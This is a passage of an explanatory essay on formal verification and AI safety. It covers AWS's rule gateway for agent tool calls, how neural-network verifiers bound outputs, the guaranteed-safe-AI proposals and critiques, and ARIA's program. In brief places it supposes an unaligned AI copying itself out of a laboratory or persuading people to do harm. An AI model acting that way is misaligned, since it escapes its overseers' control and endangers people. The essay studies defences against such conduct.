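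|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.05% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99% |

Nobody seems to have published this share for a real agent. It surely varies with the job, and a company can raise it by writing more rules, at the risk of blocking calls the agent needs to make. The gateway may still be worth having if the share is small, because the errors that break rules may be the most damaging.

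In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), an AWS director promises "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent". Under AWS's documented assumptions, that can be true of rule enforcement. It does not mean that the agent completes 100% of its tasks correctly, which was the subject of Garman's arithmetic.

### Claims, plans and results

Some of the launch publicity overstates what the technology can do. Garman said that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", but a language model drafts the rules from ordinary prose, and misinterpretation is most likely at that step. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) acknowledged that the quality of that product's results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. *AWS greenlights autonomous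 AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes to AWS the idea that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other, but testing a policy in one scenario does not prove that it holds in others.

The customers named at the launch have mostly described plans. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders must follow. Delta Air Lines plans to check that its agents follow airline policy. Presidio, a technology services company, told Millward that it had been experimenting with the service. These accounts are evidence of demand, but they don't include a count of the harmful calls that Greenlight stopped or the legitimate ones it blocked.

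Automated Reasoning checks have been on sale for longer, but the customer results can be hard to interpret. AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* reports that the car maker Lucid Motors cut the time it needs for a financial forecast from weeks to less than a minute. This is the speed of a whole forecasting system, in which the checks were one part, and it does not show whether the checks made the forecasts more accurate.

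### How much carries over from cloud software

Like a request to open a file in S3, a tool call has a user, an action and a few named values, and a separate program allows or refuses it. This gives an agent the kind of clear boundary that Dodds considers important for a useful specification, even though nobody can specify the model behind it. If the shop switches to a newer model, rules such as the $500 limit still apply, whereas a proof about the old model would probably be useless. The shop does have to update the rules when it changes its tools or policies.

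The comparison is weaker for the policies themselves, because AWS's access policies were already in a formal language, while a shop's refund policy is in English. Somebody has to decide whether "own orders" includes a gift that another person paid for, and whether "up to $500" applies to each payment, each order or each customer. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says the security, legal, communications and finance departments all need a say in the rules. He says finance can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

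A shop also has no equivalent of the old authorization engine, whose answers AWS could treat as correct. It may have records of thousands of refunds, but it probably never noted which ones it should have refused, so employees would have to review a sample and decide.

The method therefore suits actions whose danger is visible in the call itself, such as making a large payment, deleting a database or accessing another customer's records. When the right decision depends on whether a lamp arrived broken, the shop still needs evidence of its condition on arrival.

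## Whether a learned model itself can be verified

A gateway can block a $5,000 refund, but the model behind the agent decides whether a customer with a broken lamp deserves $80. To prove anything about that decision, researchers have to examine the model itself. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters, come from training, and anyone with the model file can read all of them. Researchers can already prove some facts about the results of such calculations, but they disagree about whether proofs can establish what people most want to know, such as whether a model's decisions will harm anyone.

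### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Most networks consist of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and passes on the sum, often after replacing it with 0 if it is negative. Suppose a unit calculates 2x1 − x2, where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. These bounds hold for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. A verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has bounds on the network's final output.

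The bounds become too loose when a calculation uses the same value twice. Call the unit's result u. The difference u − u is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the interval for u has to allow for the smallest value minus the largest and the largest minus the smallest. It gets [0.5 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.5], or [−0.6, 0.6]. (Intel's symbolic simulation loses information in much the same way when it replaces a signal with X.)

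This is common in real networks, which usually choose the option with the highest score and calculate all the scores from the same units. If the score for "go" is u and the score for "stop" is u + 0.3, "stop" always wins by 0.3. But the verifier cannot prove that "stop" wins, because its interval for "stop", [0.8, 1.4], overlaps its interval for "go", [0.5, 1.1].

One remedy is to cut the region into smaller boxes. If the verifier divides the range of each input into four equal parts, it gets 16 boxes. Within each box u varies by at most 0.15, so "stop" wins by at least 0.15 and the proof succeeds. This works well for a network with two inputs, but for a small color image with 3,072 inputs, the number of boxes would be 1,850 digits long.

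Another remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of intervals. The difference between the scores is then (2x1 − x2 + 0.3) − (2x1 − x2), or 0.3. Formulas become less exact at units that replace negative numbers with 0. If the input z to such a unit can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the output may be either 0 or z. The verifier can use the straight line 0.75z + 0.75 as an upper limit, but at z = 0 the line gives 0.75 while the unit gives 0, and such errors grow over many layers. It can also stay exact by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases. Forty units whose inputs could be either negative or positive would then give more than a trillion combinations, so good tools start with the lines and split a unit into cases only when the bounds are too loose.

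### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest annual contest between such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove that the property holds for every permitted input, find an input that breaks it, or stop without an answer. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, on 3,618 problems about 553 networks in 30 sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets the year before.

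| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 | About 30 seconds |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| Image recognition with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | About 100 seconds |
| Image recognition, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | About 100 seconds |
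| Image recognition with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The table shows the sizes of the networks in the problems the organizers set. The largest network attempted has 138 million parameters, but a tool can run out of time without proving anything about a network, so this figure is little evidence of what the tools can handle routinely.

The properties vary with the task. The five inputs of the aircraft networks describe where another plane is and how the two planes are moving, so an engineer can write a rule for a whole class of situations, such as every case in which the other plane is far away. Nobody can describe all pictures of a stop sign this way, so a typical image problem is to check whether the network's answer for one picture stays the same when each color value changes by no more than a small amount. Even if each of 3,072 values can only stay the same or move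 one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits, which is too many to test, but a proof covers them all.

Language models are much larger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a very small one, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on random inputs, and likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. A model with three billion parameters is about 22 times the size of VGGNet16 and about 40,000 times the size of the transformers in the table, which are the closer comparison because language models are also transformers.

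Size is less of an obstacle to verification if few inputs vary. The competition includes a set of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters each but only five varying inputs. A language model takes thousands of words as input, and any of them may vary.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove something more informative about a transformer: how often it gives the right answer over all possible inputs. They used tiny models trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. To keep the proofs short, they used what they had learned about how the models reach their answers. The work needed still grew nearly as fast as the cube of a model's width, so a model 100 times as wide would need up to a million times as much. Some supporters of formal methods take this as a sign that the approach will not reach today's models in time to be useful. Gross and another member of the team,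 Rajashree Agrawal, later worked on the proofs about ordinary software libraries that Anthropic published in October 2026.

### What a proved bound leaves out

A network that labels every picture "stop sign" would pass every test of whether its answer stays the same. The rule for bank transfers had the same weakness. A more useful specification would require the right answer, but then someone would have to define mathematically what a stop sign looks like, and people who could do that would have little need for a trained network.

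A proof about one image also does not apply to the next one the camera takes. A car could run the verifier on each new image while driving if the verifier were fast enough. Even then, the result would show only that small changes to the image cannot alter the network's answer, not that the answer is correct.

Many verifiers also assume that computers calculate exactly, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks often use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, although doing the subtraction first would give the correct answer, 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in a different order. Hatfield-Dodds considers a proof completely irrelevant if it ignores this. That seems too harsh, since a wide enough margin can absorb rounding errors, and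 PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for them when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organizers still had to make an allowance for answers very close to a limit. They run every claimed counterexample on a reference system, and a tool still gets full points if the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the limit.

A verification result also depends on the verifier being correct. Most of these tools lack an equivalent of a proof assistant's small kernel, so their verdicts are harder to check. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it, so a false claim of proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. To discourage guessing, the organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. An AI model wrote most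 of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Its high rank is good evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof of the tool would be.

### Guaranteed safe AI

For some networks, a bound on the output can become a guarantee about the world. Suppose a network controls the flow of water into a tank that overflows at 100 cm. The proof needs three things, which Dalrymple and colleagues name in their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*:

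- **A world model** describes the surroundings mathematically. Each minute, the network can add up to 3 cm of water, and the people who use the tank draw off at least 1 cm.
- **A safety specification** states what must never happen. The level must not rise above 100 cm.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model.

If the level is at or below 98 cm, it cannot rise above 98 + 3 − 1 = 100 cm in the next minute, whatever the network outputs. If it is between 98 and 100 cm, the tank is safe as long as the network adds no more than 1 cm. The verifier therefore only has to show that the output is at most 1 for every input from 98 to 100, and existing tools can prove this kind of bound. Once that is proved, a tank that starts at or below 100 cm will never overflow in the world model, however long it runs.

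The framework extends this idea to much more powerful systems and less predictable surroundings. Its guarantees can be limits on risk rather than certainties. For example, for a machine that makes DNA, Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a more ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They consider a scenario in which terrorists use advanced AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, equipment such as DNA synthesizers and drones would operate only if given a proof of safety. Their other examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

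These examples differ greatly in difficulty. A login rule concerns software and has a short specification, like an AWS access policy. A chip that works only in one place also needs a trustworthy way to determine its location. A proof that a new piece of DNA is safe for people would need a mathematical account of the human body.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not one. In the tank example, a blocked outlet would let the level rise from 98 to 101 cm in a minute. The proof would still be correct, because it was about a tank with a working outlet.

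Dickson's best industrial example is the software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by certain design faults in the onboard programs. They proved nothing about parachutes, dust or the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

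Self-driving cars are a harder test for supporters of the framework, because companies have invested heavily in them and mistakes kill people. Formal methods help check parts of the cars' software, but no manufacturer supplies a proof that its car will not crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be so valuable that somebody would already be selling them if they were practical.

The difficulty is greater in biology. Dickson calculates what it would take to predict whether an unfamiliar virus is harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can have effects for years. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need about a million times as much. Inaccurate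 data is a problem even for the tank. If the sensor reads 3 cm too low, the network may add 3 cm of water when the level is really 99 cm, and the tank will overflow.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Checking its circuits might mean taking it apart. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all, and AWS's customers are in a similar position. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would help against people who alter a machine after it is built, but somebody would still have to trust the factory.

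Some of these objections apply only to the most ambitious version of the proposal. Proving that a synthesizer cannot make specific pathogens does not require simulating a human body. Its software could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could realistically use existing methods to prove that the synthesizer never prints a sequence on the list. However, the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and the terrorism scenario involves an AI system that invents a new virus.

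Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism of the whole framework. Researchers who prove a system safe in a world model still have to convince others that the model is accurate enough, so the proof only shifts the original problem to the model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

However, a world model can do more than move the problem, because it turns vague worries into assumptions that engineers can monitor. Intel's engineers monitored their assumptions about the rest of the Core i7. The tank could have a second sensor that measures the outflow and shuts the inlet if less than 1 cm leaves in a minute. Monitoring works when the assumptions are few and measurable and a safe fallback exists. A model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot's answers meets none of these conditions.

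### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro's main answer to Dickson is that engineers can design new systems whose safety can be proved, so they do not have to verify existing ones. He considers it irrelevant that no method can verify every possible program, as critics sometimes point out, because nobody needs to use the programs that cannot be verified.

Industrial experience supports him. AWS put the code that isolates customers from one another in a small component, and Microsoft changed its newer driver interface, partly to make verification easier.

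But in both cases, people chose every line of the code. A neural network's developers choose its architecture and training data, but training sets its parameters. Developers can make a network easier to bound, as researchers already do for small ones, but they cannot move "good judgment about refunds" into a small component and write it in restricted Rust. Replacing the network with ordinary code would solve this problem. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes that where it works but doubts that hand-designed software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

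A proof about a model would also need much more upkeep than one about an encryption routine, which makes the break-even condition harder to meet. Further training can change every parameter at once, so much of a proof about their exact values would have to be redone.

Omohundro disputes the objection that science has no complete rules for the physical world. He says that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has precise models that rest on them. He mentions chemists who are writing their theories in Lean. However, Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a theory's equations, but not that the equations describe a particular reactor with a worn valve. Engineers also rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations made for one purpose and fill the gaps with measurements.

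His precedent is mostly civil engineering. About five million bridges carry people safely every day, even though nobody has a perfect model of any of them. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but engineers make up for imperfect models with safety margins. If they design a bridge for twice the expected load, a 20% error in the model will not bring it down. A check on DNA has no obvious equivalent of "twice as strong", because one small change can make a harmless sequence dangerous. Bridges also do not usually face an opponent searching for a load they cannot bear.

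AWS could also correct its specification by comparing the new authorization engine with the old one. Bridge builders and biologists have no equivalent of the old engine, and a mismatch between a model of infection and reality might mean that people have died.

Omohundro also expected AI to write proofs on a scale that no human team could match, and AI models now do. Dickson doubted that this would help in time, because the hardest work lies in modeling and specification. So far, Dickson has been right about that part of the work. Anthropic's proofs concern programs and a precisely described processor, and they do not need a model of anything beyond the computer.

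In the same exchange, Omohundro described a narrower aim that matches AWS's conditions much better: making the world's infrastructure safe against AI, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. An untrusted AI could also submit a design with a proof, which a small trusted program would check before anyone used the design. Neither plan requires a proof about the model itself. The plans would not stop an AI system that persuades people to do harm, or one that obtains equipment outside the verified infrastructure, a danger he acknowledges.

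Omohundro also believes that makers of self-driving vehicles will have to supply certificates that a machine can check. The analysis behind them would have to cover both the vehicle's own movements and criminals who take control of many vehicles and block roads for extortion. A rule about braking distance could fit into the tank example's framework, but it is hard to see who could list all the ways to misuse a fleet of cars.

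### ARIA turns toward software

The largest public test of these ideas may be the Safeguarded AI program of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) cites the neural network competition, methods for verifying controllers of partly random physical systems, and public warnings about the dangers of AI. The precedents it cites come more from research than from industry.

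A revised thesis by Ammann (2026) starts from the problem that AI agents now write more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months, and the ability to check it has not kept pace. Ammann expects the same gap in science, engineering and decision-making, so the program has kept its wider ambition. But it now starts with software, the kind of object that AWS, Microsoft and Intel have verified.

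According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a 2026 call for proposals under the program treats the industrial record as a precedent but notes that formal methods have been too slow and have needed too much expertise to use widely. The call asks teams to build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with AI doing much of the proving. The argument is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker can reject a bad proof whether a person or an AI wrote it.

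Keystone, one of the funded projects, is close to AWS's work. Its researchers want to verify the software that receives people's questions, runs a language model on them and returns the answers. Many customers' questions may share one graphics processor, so a fault could let one customer see another's data or shut everybody out. AWS proved a similar kind of separation for virtual machines. The software's components have clear boundaries and many users, and people broadly agree on what the components must not do. The proof would hold for any model the software runs, but it would not guarantee that the model's answers are true or harmless.

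Others have moved in the same direction. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) used to cover guaranteed safe AI. It dropped its old name because the original vision seemed too much like science fiction, easier security work looked more valuable, and the word "guarantee" seemed misleading. Security specialists often compare defenses, which can include proofs, to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover.

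Ratings from small groups of experts also suggest that work on ordinary code is more cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) scores proposals for importance, on a scale from −10 to 100, and separately for cost-effectiveness. Research on provably preventing specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of a laboratory, scores 35 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Using AI to write more secure code scores 41 for importance and 0.12 for cost-effectiveness, which is four times as high. The six-point gap in importance means little because the groups were small and the scale may exaggerate extreme opinions.
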